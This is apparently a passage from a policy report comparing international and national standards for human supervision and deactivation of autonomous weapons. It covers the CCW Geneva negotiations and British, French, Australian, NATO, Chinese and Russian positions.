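The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a more exact account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted it from a theory of when people are morally responsible for their actions. Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The second, tracing, requires that the system's actions trace back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its actions. The "system" here includes the people and procedures around the machine.

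Suppose a commander sends a munition to stop enemy tanks from reaching a bridge. An operator watches a map that shows each possible target as an icon, and has an abort button that never fails. The munition finds a tank that its crew abandoned the day before. Villagers are climbing over it, stripping it for parts.

The commander's reason for attacking does not apply to a wreck, and the villagers are a strong reason not to attack. But the munition only matches shapes, and this icon looks like all the others on the operator's map. Neither the munition nor the operator responds to the facts that matter, so the tracking condition fails. The operator could stop the attack but does not know there is a reason to.

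The tracing condition can fail in the same attack. The engineers knew their software could not tell a wreck from a working tank, but knew nothing about this stretch of road. The commander knew the road but assumed the software would ignore wrecks. The operator had learned little beyond how to use the button. None of them understood enough of what might happen to answer for the strike.

Live video, better training and a minute to decide would fix much of this and make the stop button useful. But a weapon can also meet both conditions without a button. The CAPTOR mine did, because its position and sensors made it behave as the people who laid it intended, and they understood what it would do. The philosophical account makes a good case for supervision wherever the facts may change after launch, but not for a duty to be able to stop every autonomous weapon.

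### The text negotiated in Geneva

Since 2024, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has worked from a draft called the "rolling text", which its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of talks. The group decides by consensus, so any one member can block a result. The drafts use the term "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS.

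The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated December 18, records wording on which the group had provisional consensus. It states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use and effects of these weapons within the law. To ensure this, states "should" keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations. They should also limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements so that users can anticipate and control the effects. Finally, they should not let a weapon significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during the mission.

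The draft also asked states to ensure that people can switch a weapon off in good time "and/or" that it has a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization. A munition with no radio link could therefore comply by destroying itself after a set time.

The three "self-" terms appear in the convention's 1996 rules on mines, where self-deactivation means that a mine stops working when a part such as its battery runs out. Those mechanisms mainly protect people who come across leftover mines after the fighting, not people near a target during an attack.

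| Text | What it asks for | Would a timer be enough, with no link? |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC, 2019 | Supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate, as a minimum | No |
| ICRC, position of 2021 | Effective supervision, timely intervention and deactivation, as part of a combination of measures | Probably not, if every measure applies to every weapon |
| ICRC, paper of December 2025 | The same or, "where necessary", self-destruction or self-neutralization | Sometimes |
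| GGE on LAWS, draft of December 2025 | Timely deactivation, self-termination or both | Yes |
| US directive, 2023 | If the weapon cannot keep to its limits, it ends the engagement or gets more operator input | Yes |

On this point, the Geneva draft was closer to American policy than to the ICRC's 2019 demand. But it went further than the American directive in another respect, because it called for states to restrict these weapons to military objects within a defined perimeter.

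Support for negotiating on the basis of the draft grew quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Brazil delivered a joint statement for 42 countries. They called an earlier version of the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and said they were "ready to move ahead". The number had passed 70 by the end of the March 2026 session, after a group of African states joined, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. These states agreed to start negotiating from the text, but did not promise to accept any particular clause, including the one on deactivation.

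The text lost some of its content before the group adopted it. By the summer of 2026, the chair's draft no longer limited the weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature, and it had no ban on targeting people. In August the ICRC urged states to include both provisions and to keep the measures on human judgement and control, saying their "current level of detail" "must not be lost".

The last week of talks began on August 31. A machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), shows that on September 3 the chair removed a paragraph that had attracted too many objections. The Austrian delegate regretted the loss and said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing and other issues. The chair moved the paragraphs on the role of the human to an informal session that night because many delegations saw them as a single package.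 Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* reports that the United States sought flexibility in the text, including on human judgment.

The report that the group adopted on September 4 still calls for control and human judgement. But the December wording had only provisional consensus, and delegations reworked the passages on control until the end, so it would be a mistake to quote the December clause on deactivation as text that states adopted.

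Delegations also disagree about the meaning of the wording they did adopt. According to a United Nations transcript from that day, Turkey said that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing law, and that they do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. The first point is the more serious challenge to the ICRC, because it would leave the adopted wording with no force of its own. The second is less serious, because a supervisor can be able to step in without steering the weapon the whole time.

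The report's definition might also make a duty to deactivate harder to apply. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains that the definition covers any combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by the person operating it. The combination can be a network in which different sensors find the target on different days. Switching off a ship's gun is easy to define, but for a network that changes like this, a treaty would have to specify which part must stop and who has the authority to stop it.

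Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) finds that the report does not fully reflect the progress made, but gives a sufficient foundation for negotiations. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, but he still wanted to negotiate on what was left.

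### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The convention's members had to decide what to do with the report at their Review Conference in November 2026. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a legally binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 of the 128 members as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

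Supporters of a binding protocol did not get a mandate to negotiate one. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that the week began with a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. During the final night, by about two in the morning on Saturday, November 21, this had become a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", with the question of legal force put off. Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

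The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. This forum is therefore very unlikely to adopt a binding duty to supervise and deactivate before 2029, and Russia or the United States could still block it then.

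Supporters do better in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In late 2025, 156 states voted for L.41, a resolution on autonomous weapons. Its main request was for the convention's members to complete their set of elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). A large majority voted to continue the talks, but a state could vote for the resolution without believing that every autonomous weapon needs an off switch.

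The supporters could also write a treaty outside the convention, as other states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Løvold thinks they will now have to. Such a treaty could include a stricter rule on supervision, but it would bind only the states that joined. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither of the earlier treaties.

### Would the duty outlaw ship guns and homing missiles?

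The main objection to a general duty is that it would cover weapons that armed forces have used for decades with little controversy. If "timely" intervention means stopping the weapon before it does any harm, the AIM-120 missile fails because nobody can recall it, and the Phalanx gun might fail too. Work's warning about a return to unguided bombs applies here, because a rule about autonomous weapons would not cover unguided bombs, which select no targets.

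Supporters reply first that a system's inclusion in the definition does not make it illegal. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records France arguing in September 2025 that the definition should stay broad. Several delegations added that inclusion does not amount to prohibition, because the prohibitions come in a separate part of the text. This is true, but a duty to supervise and deactivate would still apply to everything the definition covers unless the treaty made exceptions.

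The better reply is to look at each weapon individually. A pilot who fires a homing missile at a particular aircraft has chosen the target, and the September 2026 report's definition probably excludes such a missile. Before the group adopted the definition, the chair stated for the record that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation, and not a class of objects from which the weapon makes its own choice. The Pentagon distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons in nearly the same way.

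The definition covers the Phalanx gun, since it can select and engage an aircraft with people in it, but the gun already meets most of the ICRC's limits. It fires at missiles and aircraft within a short range of the ship, while its crew is on board and able to shut it down. It is reasonable to read "timely" as requiring the crew to stop the gun from firing further after a mistake, since no human could do more. The Pentagon's definition of an operator-supervised weapon requires little more than this. The ICRC also lists missiles among the targets that are military by nature, so the gun's target is less likely to be civilian, although a civilian airliner that strayed too close would still be in danger.

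The Harpy is much harder to reconcile with the duty. It searches for enemy radars, and the ICRC counts military radars as military by nature, so it passes the test on targets. But it can search for two and a half hours without supervision. If self-destruction at the end of the search satisfies the duty, the Harpy could be legal, even though civilians might move in beside the radar during the search. If someone must be able to call it off, the duty would outlaw a type of weapon that has been in service since the 1990s. The words "where necessary" in the ICRC's 2025 paper allow either interpretation.

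The objection therefore succeeds against a duty to be able to abort every autonomous attack, but not against a duty that depends on how much can change between launch and strike. Such a rule could allow the homing missile and the ship's gun while requiring a long-range weapon that searches for its own targets to have a supervisor or a much shorter search. Supporters would have to admit that the rule bans some existing weapons. They would also have to specify how long a weapon may search unsupervised, which neither the ICRC's position nor the December draft does.

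## Britain, France, Australia and NATO: control across the whole life of a weapon

Several American allies hold that people control a weapon through every decision that shapes what it will do: what the government buys, how engineers design and test the weapon, how the forces train its operators, which rules of engagement apply and, finally, whether to fire. This control starts years before launch, whereas a duty to supervise and deactivate matters most in the minutes between launch and strike. The ability to stop an attack may be one of these controls, but in their view a weapon can lack it and still be under human control.

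Sanders (2024), in *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI*, uses a rifle to explain control across the whole life of a weapon. A government decides to buy the rifle, testers check that it performs as expected, lawyers confirm that its use would be lawful, instructors teach soldiers its limits, and commanders decide when they may fire. These steps all control the rifle, although nobody can call back the bullet. The comparison is weaker for a weapon that searches for its own target, because a bullet goes where the soldier aimed it and arrives almost at once.

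The idea has had international backing since 2019, when the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted guiding principles. The text, which SIPRI reproduces, calls for considering human responsibility "across the entire life cycle of the weapons system" and adds that interaction between people and machines may take various forms and happen at various stages. Governments could accept this wording whether or not they want a supervisor for every attack.

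### Britain: live supervision or preset limits

Britain requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) says this could mean "some form of real-time human supervision", or control through operational parameters that people set in advance. These might include where a weapon may search, how long it may run and what it may attack.

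The ministry argues that always requiring live supervision could be an unnecessary constraint. For example, a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles may need defences that fire faster than a human could react. But the British policy does not restrict the use of preset limits to weapons that must respond within seconds. A commander could also set parameters for a munition that spends two hours searching for a target, and the policy leaves open whether that would be appropriate.

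The ministry says Britain has no "fully autonomous weapon systems" and does not intend to develop them. It defines these as weapons that identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement. Since setting parameters counts as involvement, a weapon could choose its own targets with nobody watching and still not be "fully autonomous" under this definition. The promise therefore excludes far fewer weapons than it would under the American definition. Richard Moyes of Article 36 sat on the ministry's AI ethics panel, but the ministry says the panel had no part in its policy on lethal autonomous weapons.

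More detailed orders came in November 2024 with Joint Service Publication 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It adopts the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control" but says people exercise this control through context-appropriate involvement. The ministry declines to list acceptable and unacceptable systems, because it holds that compliance depends on how a system does something and not on what it does. Where the directive uses the word "must", defence staff have to comply. Among other things, they must:

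- state, for each agreed use, where human involvement takes place and who is ultimately responsible, and look at this again if the use changes;
- define the conditions in which the AI is meant to work, and limit its behaviour, for example by area, time or function;
- demonstrate that it behaves safely when it meets inputs outside those conditions;
- monitor the surroundings and the AI's performance while it is in use.

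Operators need training in how the system behaves and where it fails, so that they trust it neither too much nor too little. The training should include unusual cases that force the team to work in other ways. Projects that use AI in "kinetic effects", meaning physical attacks, get special attention. If a project's ethical risk remains critical after safeguards, the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, ministers must approve it.

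None of this creates a general duty to let an operator abort an attack. The closest clause requires staff to take an operational system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, and to keep it out of use until the appropriate officials have reviewed it. That could ground a faulty drone fleet after a bad strike, but it would not give anyone the means to stop the strike itself. The ministry also wants designers to consider whether a system should "fail safe" or "fail operational" when it leaves its intended conditions. A weapon that fails safe might break off its attack, while one that fails operational keeps working, which may well be the better choice for a ship's missile defence.

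The ministry admits that its directive is partly an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Project teams that cannot meet a requirement may adapt it, as long as they assess and manage the added risk.

### France: full autonomy renounced, partial autonomy under command

France bases its position on the chain of command. In 2019 the defence minister, Florence Parly, said that France refused to entrust life-and-death decisions to a machine that acted fully autonomously and escaped all human control. In April 2021 the Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the minister, published an opinion that distinguished such machines from partially autonomous weapons.

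The committee defined a fully autonomous lethal weapon as one that could change its own operating rules, go beyond the framework its commanders had set, and attack without the command assessing the situation. It concluded that France should renounce such weapons, but still favoured research into autonomy, partly so that French forces could defend themselves against other countries' weapons.

A partially autonomous lethal weapon may use software to identify, classify and engage targets, but it must stay within its assigned mission. Commanders set the mission's objective and its limits of time and space. The weapon may not assign itself a new mission or change its rules of engagement.

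The Pentagon counts a munition that searches a valley for one model of tank as autonomous. France could class it as partially autonomous, since a commander chose the valley, the kind of target and the length of the search. France has thus renounced weapons that act outside their orders, while keeping many that the United States would put through senior review. It gives up little of military value because, as Australia told the Geneva talks in 2018, "uncontrolled or unpredictable systems have no military utility" (Australian Mission to the UN in Geneva, *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*).

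France has gone further than Britain on the ability to stop a weapon, at least in its diplomatic proposals. In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks, it joined Germany and five other European states in proposing that people approve any substantial change to a weapon's mission and be able to deactivate the weapon when necessary, unless that is technically infeasible. The exception could cover any munition without a radio link, though it is unclear whether it would apply if the designers could have fitted a link but chose not to.

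### Australia's "system of control"

Australia set out the most systematic version of the life-cycle view in a 2019 paper for the Geneva talks. It described a "system of control" that, in a phrase that Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* quotes, "incrementally builds upon itself". Sanders counts nine stages, beginning with a government's strategic priorities and ending with a review after the weapon's use. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, arranges them in five groups, with the review applying to all of them:

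1. **Foundations and design.** Law, policy and government direction shape the weapon from the start. Designers settle what it should do, where the forces may use it, what safeguards it needs and how people will interact with it.
2. **Testing and acceptance.** Testers verify the software, measure its reliability and identify its limits. Lawyers carry out the review of new weapons that Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires. Personnel train and gain certification.
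3. **Preparation.** The government and military leaders give strategic guidance, choose the weapons for an operation and decide the parameters within which they will work.
4. **The decision to deploy.** The government approves the deployment, planners put the force together, and its members complete further training and certification.
5. **The decision to employ.** Commanders apply targeting permissions, operating procedures and rules of engagement, and authorise the use of force.

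The forces must also keep an auditable record of decisions, so that a review after an attack can trace a mistake to an earlier stage.

A restriction at one stage can make up for something the weapon cannot do at a later stage. Sanders gives the example of proportionality, the rule against attacks that would cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Whether an attack is proportionate depends on the time, the place and the course of the battle, which a machine may be unable to judge. Programmers or commanders could then bar the weapon from any strike that needs such a judgment.

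Reviewers might also have to decide whether the weapon can detect other objects within the blast radius and abort by itself. A human would then not need a way to stop the strike, but this safeguard depends on the weapon recognising an object such as a bus. Sanders concludes that, with the right design and limits on deployment, a fully autonomous weapon could lawfully carry out lethal strikes with no human intervention after the decision to deploy it.

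Devitt defends the same approach on psychological grounds. Some weapons act faster than people can think. Others, such as an uncrewed submarine crossing the deep ocean at a few knots, do so little for so long that a supervisor's attention will drift. Watching either in real time achieves little. Devitt proposes that commanders study the weapon in simulation, with fast decisions slowed down and slow ones sped up, and then sign an "advance control directive" setting out the weapon's permitted missions, its limits and who is responsible for what.

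The proposal is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. Australia has not adopted it. One weakness of the analogy is that patients accept risks to their own bodies, whereas a commander would be accepting risks on behalf of anyone near the target.

Australia's current rules let an official decide how people will control a military AI capability. The Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) makes an "Accountable Officer" answerable for each AI capability at its current stage of life. That officer must ensure that the capability has an appropriate "control model", which describes how people exercise control while the capability operates. Examples include humans in or on the loop, teams of humans and machines, and machines teamed with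 other machines. The department does not require any of these models to include a way for a person to stop an attack.

### NATO's principle and the Political Declaration

NATO's AI principles and the US-led Political Declaration both refer directly to switching systems off. NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in defence in October 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in July 2024. Under one of these, governability, AI applications must allow for appropriate interaction between humans and machines, the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and "the ability to take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation of systems", when those systems behave in unintended ways.

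NATO's principle closely follows the Pentagon's Governable principle and, like it, covers only unintended behaviour. But NATO's wording is looser, because it lists disengagement and deactivation as examples of possible steps and does not specify that a human operator must take them.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague in February 2023. The first version called on states to design military AI with the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that showed unintended behaviour. The revised text, which other governments began to endorse that November, called instead for appropriate safeguards, such as "the ability to respond, for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems". A state could now argue that another safeguard was enough. The Declaration states that its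 guidelines are not legally binding, and NATO's principles are also political commitments.

By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the Declaration, including Britain, France and Australia but not China or Russia. The Australian Department of Defence still treated it as a commitment in March 2026, when it described its new policy as a way to carry out the Declaration. The United States, by contrast, has become less willing to sign international texts on the subject.

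That reluctance was visible at the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, held in A Coruña, Spain, on February 4 and 5, 2026, where only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the summit's document. Its 20 principles affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourage clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. The Netherlands and South Korea began the series in The Hague, where the first summit produced a "Call to Action". The second, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action" that about 60 countries endorsed, including the United States but not China.

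Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine signed the document at A Coruña, but the United States and China declined. The document was not binding, so signing it created no legal duty. The United States, which initiated the Political Declaration, stayed out of a text that many of its closest allies accepted. Declining to sign did not withdraw it from the Declaration, which is a separate commitment.

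### When everyone is responsible

Critics of the life-cycle view object that when many people share control of a weapon, it may be that none of them really has it. Suppose that testers approve a munition for use against vehicles in open desert. A year later, officers at a headquarters allow its use on the edge of a town because they assume that the legal review covered this. The operator launches it within the rules, and it destroys an ambulance that its sensors cannot distinguish from a military truck. The testers, the officers and the operator can each attribute the error to a decision that someone else made.

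Sanders broadly supports the Australian approach but sees this danger, and warns against letting legal compliance become "someone else's problem". The Australian Human Rights Commission argued this more strongly to a parliamentary inquiry. The Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues* reports that the Commission listed programmers, manufacturers, commanders, subordinates and political leaders as people who might be liable, and feared a "responsibility vacuum" in which none of them was.

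The governments respond by naming who is accountable at each stage. Australia requires officials to document each transfer from one Accountable Officer to the next, and to pass on the technology's risks, limitations and control model. An officer who delegates authority remains accountable. Britain requires an analysis showing that there is "no accountability gap", and each large defence organisation must have a Responsible AI Senior Officer. According to the UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*, every major organisation in the ministry has now appointed one. These rules would help with the ambulance, because the British directive would require staff to reassess who controls the munition, and how, when it was moved from the desert to the town.

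Rain Liivoja, a law professor, gave the inquiry another answer, that the state that chose to use an autonomous weapon would still be responsible if it went wrong. Criminal liability usually requires a person who acted with intent and knowledge, and in such cases there may be no such person. The parliamentary subcommittee accepted this argument, which is probably right about the law. But holding the state liable afterwards does not give anyone control over the attack while it is happening.

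Naming officials has a similar limit. It can settle who must answer for a decision, but an official who approved the weapon's software two years ago cannot know that an ambulance has just turned into the road. Article 36 (2019) raised this point about the guiding principles, arguing that at least some of the human interaction should take place where people can consider the operational context. It noted that "context" could mean a particular attack or something as broad as use at sea.

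The allied policies can largely meet this objection, because the life cycle also includes rules of engagement and the order to fire. But they do not specify how recent or detailed a commander's knowledge must be when giving that order. This gap matters most for a munition that spends hours searching for a target.

The last stage can also be rushed. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, describes a commander with ninety seconds to approve a target recommended by a coalition partner's AI. The commander neither built nor reviewed the system, and another country was responsible for most of the earlier controls. The commander asks a legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" According to the article, Australia's 2026 policy sets out principles but no operational standard for that decision. Britain addresses this at least in part, since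 its directive requires the responsible officer to be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy before British forces use it.

Control across a weapon's whole life cycle also depends on allowing enough time for the early stages. The UK government's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* announces a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce to bring AI systems to the front line sooner. Faster delivery need not weaken testing, but a government that relies on testing instead of an abort command has less room to shorten the tests.

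### The standards compared

All of these weapons remain subject to the law of war, whatever the policies require. The last column of the table shows only how binding the policies themselves are.

| State or body | Standard | Must a person be able to stop the weapon? | Is self-termination enough? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Meaningful human control through context-appropriate human involvement | No general duty | It can be, if it suits the context | Internal policy; its "must" clauses bind defence staff |
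| France | No fully autonomous lethal weapons; others stay within limits set by command | Yes, where technically feasible, under its 2022 joint proposal | Perhaps, where deactivation by a person is not feasible | National policy and a diplomatic proposal |
| Australia | Accountable officials and a control model that suits the system | No general duty | It can be, if the Accountable Officer finds it appropriate | Internal policy |
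| NATO | Governability | Not expressly; deactivation is one example of a response to unintended behaviour | Probably | Political commitment, not legally binding |
| Political Declaration | Appropriate safeguards against failure | Not expressly; deactivation is one example | Probably | Not legally binding |

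## China and Russia: a narrow ban and national discretion

China and Russia stayed out of the US-led Political Declaration, but like the states that endorsed it, they would let each government decide how its forces control autonomous weapons. China has proposed a treaty ban on autonomous weapons that combine five features, one of which is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. Russia opposes any new binding rules, although it accepts that autonomous weapons should have some means of deactivation.

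### China's five features

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), submitted to the expert group in Geneva, divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states would prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they would regulate. An unacceptable weapon has these characteristics:

- lethality, meaning a large enough payload and the means to kill;
- autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control "during the entire process of executing a task";
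- impossibility of termination, meaning that once the weapon has started, "there is no way to terminate the operation";
- indiscriminate killing, meaning that the weapon kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- evolution, meaning that the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its functions and capabilities beyond human expectations.

China's paper proposes a ban only on systems with "all of the five characteristics", although the preceding paragraph introduces the list with the words "should include but not limited to", which might suggest that any one is enough. Acheson (2022), in *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons*, reports that Chinese delegates to the July 2022 talks also insisted on taking the five together and would not let other states single any of them out. A weapon that nobody can stop would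 therefore fall outside the ban unless it also had the other four characteristics.

In China's view, acceptable weapons can be highly autonomous but are "always under human control", meaning that people can use them securely and reliably, suspend them "at any time", and follow the basic principles of the law of war. Taken literally, "at any time" is stricter than the Geneva draft of December 2025, which would have accepted a self-destruct timer in place of an operator.

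But China does not propose to make this a common legal duty. It wants states to choose measures "based on their own national situation", with different rules for different kinds of weapon. It also recommends training, human-machine interaction throughout a weapon's life, and self-restraint in research, and suggests that states might start with ethical norms.

### A munition with an abort command

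Suppose an army launches an explosive munition that flies to a valley and searches for one model of tank. The munition selects which tank to attack, but an operator can call it off by radio at any point.

China's ban would not cover this munition, because the abort command lets the operator terminate the operation, which is enough to exclude it. The munition also attacks only one kind of target and does not learn. It is lethal, but whether it is autonomous in China's sense is debatable, because an operator who can step in arguably keeps control even without doing so. China would probably call the munition acceptable as long as commanders used it lawfully.

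If the designers leave out the radio link, nobody can stop the munition, although a timer might count as a "way to terminate the operation". The ban still would not apply, because the munition targets only tanks and does not learn. But it does not fit China's description of an acceptable weapon either, because nobody can suspend it.

| China's test | Tank-hunting munition with a working abort command | The same munition with no link | Imagined weapon that attacks anyone, cannot be stopped and teaches itself new functions |
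|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human intervention or control during the whole task? | Arguably not | Probably | Yes |
| No way to terminate it? | No, the operator can abort | Yes, unless a timer counts | Yes |
| Kills regardless of target? | No | No | Yes |
| Evolves beyond expectations? | No | No | Yes |
| Within the ban? | No | No | Yes |
| Fits the "acceptable" description? | Probably | No | No |

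The two categories therefore leave a gap, and the Israeli Harpy, which searches for radars without human supervision, seems to fall into it. Letting each country decide what to do with such weapons would close the gap and fit the rest of the paper better than the alternative, which is to treat every weapon outside the ban as acceptable and require that people be able to suspend it. That requirement would outlaw the Harpy in its unsupervised form, and perhaps homing missiles too if they counted as autonomous, which would be odd for a proposal that warns against general restrictions.

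### China's reasons and its critics

China wants the talks to concentrate on weapons with "autonomous killing capabilities" and to leave out, for example, a highly autonomous drone that only gathers intelligence. It argues that a narrow subject makes agreement more likely, because much of the technology also has civilian uses and a broader discussion would raise more concerns.

China's second reason is that autonomy helps militarily, by letting forces depend less on people and outside support and by helping weapons adapt and survive on the battlefield. A weapon that performs some steps of an attack by itself does not necessarily strike indiscriminately, so China believes a general ban could weaken countries' legitimate defence and even their right to use the technology peacefully. China also asks negotiators to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones, and weapons that target equipment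 from those that target people, although its own proposed ban makes neither distinction.

China offers the convention's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a model. The protocol prohibits lasers designed to blind people permanently but lets armies keep lasers for other purposes, such as measuring distance. It shows that states can agree to ban a small class of weapons without banning the underlying technology.

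China's proposed ban may cover no real weapons. An army has little reason to build a machine that kills regardless of target and cannot be switched off, because it would endanger the army's own soldiers too. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks. A manufacturer could also escape the ban by adding an off switch, or by preventing the software from learning after launch. China first proposed the five features in 2018, as a definition of lethal autonomous weapons in general. An article in the *Chinese Journal of International Politics*, quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, calls that definition "somewhat narrow".

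The Red Cross would prohibit a sentry gun that fires at approaching people, because it targets human beings. China's narrower ban would permit the same gun if somebody could turn it off, or if it did not learn.

Canada raised a related problem in July 2022, when it asked whether the emphasis on lethality could allow non-lethal autonomous weapons. According to Acheson, China replied that it saw no problem with including lethality because the five features form a package. That reply strengthens Canada's objection, because if a weapon must have all five features to fall under the ban, making it non-lethal is enough to exempt it.

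The ban is only half of China's proposal. By 2022 China no longer used the five features to define the whole subject, but only to identify the worst weapons. It added a second category for states to regulate, with a demand that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time. This category would make up for the ban's narrowness if it carried binding duties, but China leaves those to each country. The ban could still prevent a future weapon that rewrites its own behaviour, and such a weapon is easier to prohibit before anyone depends on it, but it would do little about current weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) points out that armed forces have already used drones and targeting platforms with significant autonomous functions in recent conflicts.

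China's later *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the convention's members that November, is more general. It calls for a balance between "legitimate military security needs and humanitarian concerns" and for the expert group to continue its work, but it does not repeat the five features. The omission is weak evidence of a change in policy, because the paper also covers mine clearance and the convention's membership, and China may have seen no need to restate the features there.

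### Russia: existing law and a choice of controls

Russia rejects sorting weapons into "bad" and "good" ones according to the political preferences of some states. It directs this objection at Western and campaigners' proposals, but the objection could also apply to China's two categories. Russia opposed both a binding treaty and a moratorium in its *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), arguing that the law of war already applies in full to autonomous weapons and does not need to be modernised for them. Britain also told the 2022 talks that existing law was suitable for regulating new capabilities, though it wanted a manual on how to apply it.

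Russia defends its position on humanitarian grounds. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, it wrote that autonomous weapons can be more accurate than human operators and can reduce the harm caused by operators' errors, their mental or physical state, and their "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes". The claim about accuracy is similar to the American case for automated targeting. Including ethical attitudes counts against Russia's argument, because those attitudes may also lead an operator to call off an attack.

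On control, the 2021 paper states that "not only direct operation can ensure effective human control over the machine". Russia means that people can control a weapon without steering it or approving each shot. The 2024 submission lists eight means of control, which include:

- making the weapon more reliable and tolerant of faults;
- limiting its targets, running time, area and scale of use;
- intervening and deactivating it in time;
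- testing it in real operating conditions;
- letting only trained people manage it.

Much of this resembles the British and Australian view that control extends across a weapon's life. But Russia rejects any common standard by which other states could judge whether a given combination of measures is enough. It wants the forms and methods of control to "remain at the discretion of States", and regards "meaningful human control" as a political phrase with no general relation to law.

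Russia's 2024 submission also contains a strong passage on interruptibility, which on its own might suggest a position close to the Red Cross's. Russia wrote that the control system of an autonomous weapon "should provide for intervention by a human operator or the upper-level control system", including partial or complete deactivation. Among the measures that "could be effective" in reducing risk, it listed continuous monitoring by an operator who can order an emergency end to a combat mission.

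Russia's other statements weaken that impression. The "upper-level control system" could be another machine, so the intervention need not come from a human. Russia suggests continuous monitoring but does not require it. Right after the passage on deactivation, it repeats that states may choose their own methods and may use means other than direct control. A government could accept the whole submission and still field a weapon that no person can call off, if it decided that tests and limits on the area of use gave it enough control.

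Russia's definition narrows the subject further, to a "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that carries out its missions "without any involvement of the operator". "Ordnance" normally includes bombs, missiles and other munitions, so the definition would probably exclude a loitering munition, even one that chose its own target and that nobody could stop. It could still cover an uncrewed vehicle that fired a gun.

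In 2022, Cuba asked how a human could be accountable for a weapon that operates without human involvement. Russia answered that the individual who decides to use the weapon is responsible. Its 2024 submission likewise assigns responsibility to the official who gives the weapon its mission and orders its use, and says this official should have adequate knowledge of how the weapon works.

Russia told the United Nations in 2025 that it had adopted a "Concept" in 2022 for how its armed forces develop and use weapons with AI. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), describes it as internal guidelines on human accountability. He interprets Russia's position as allowing commanders to keep oversight through mission planning and the authority to abort, without approving every engagement.

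### What Washington and Beijing have said together

The clearest joint commitment to human control by American and Chinese leaders concerns nuclear weapons. On November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, which notes that this was not a formal agreement. The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that the leaders were not responding to a fear that either country was about to hand control to AI.

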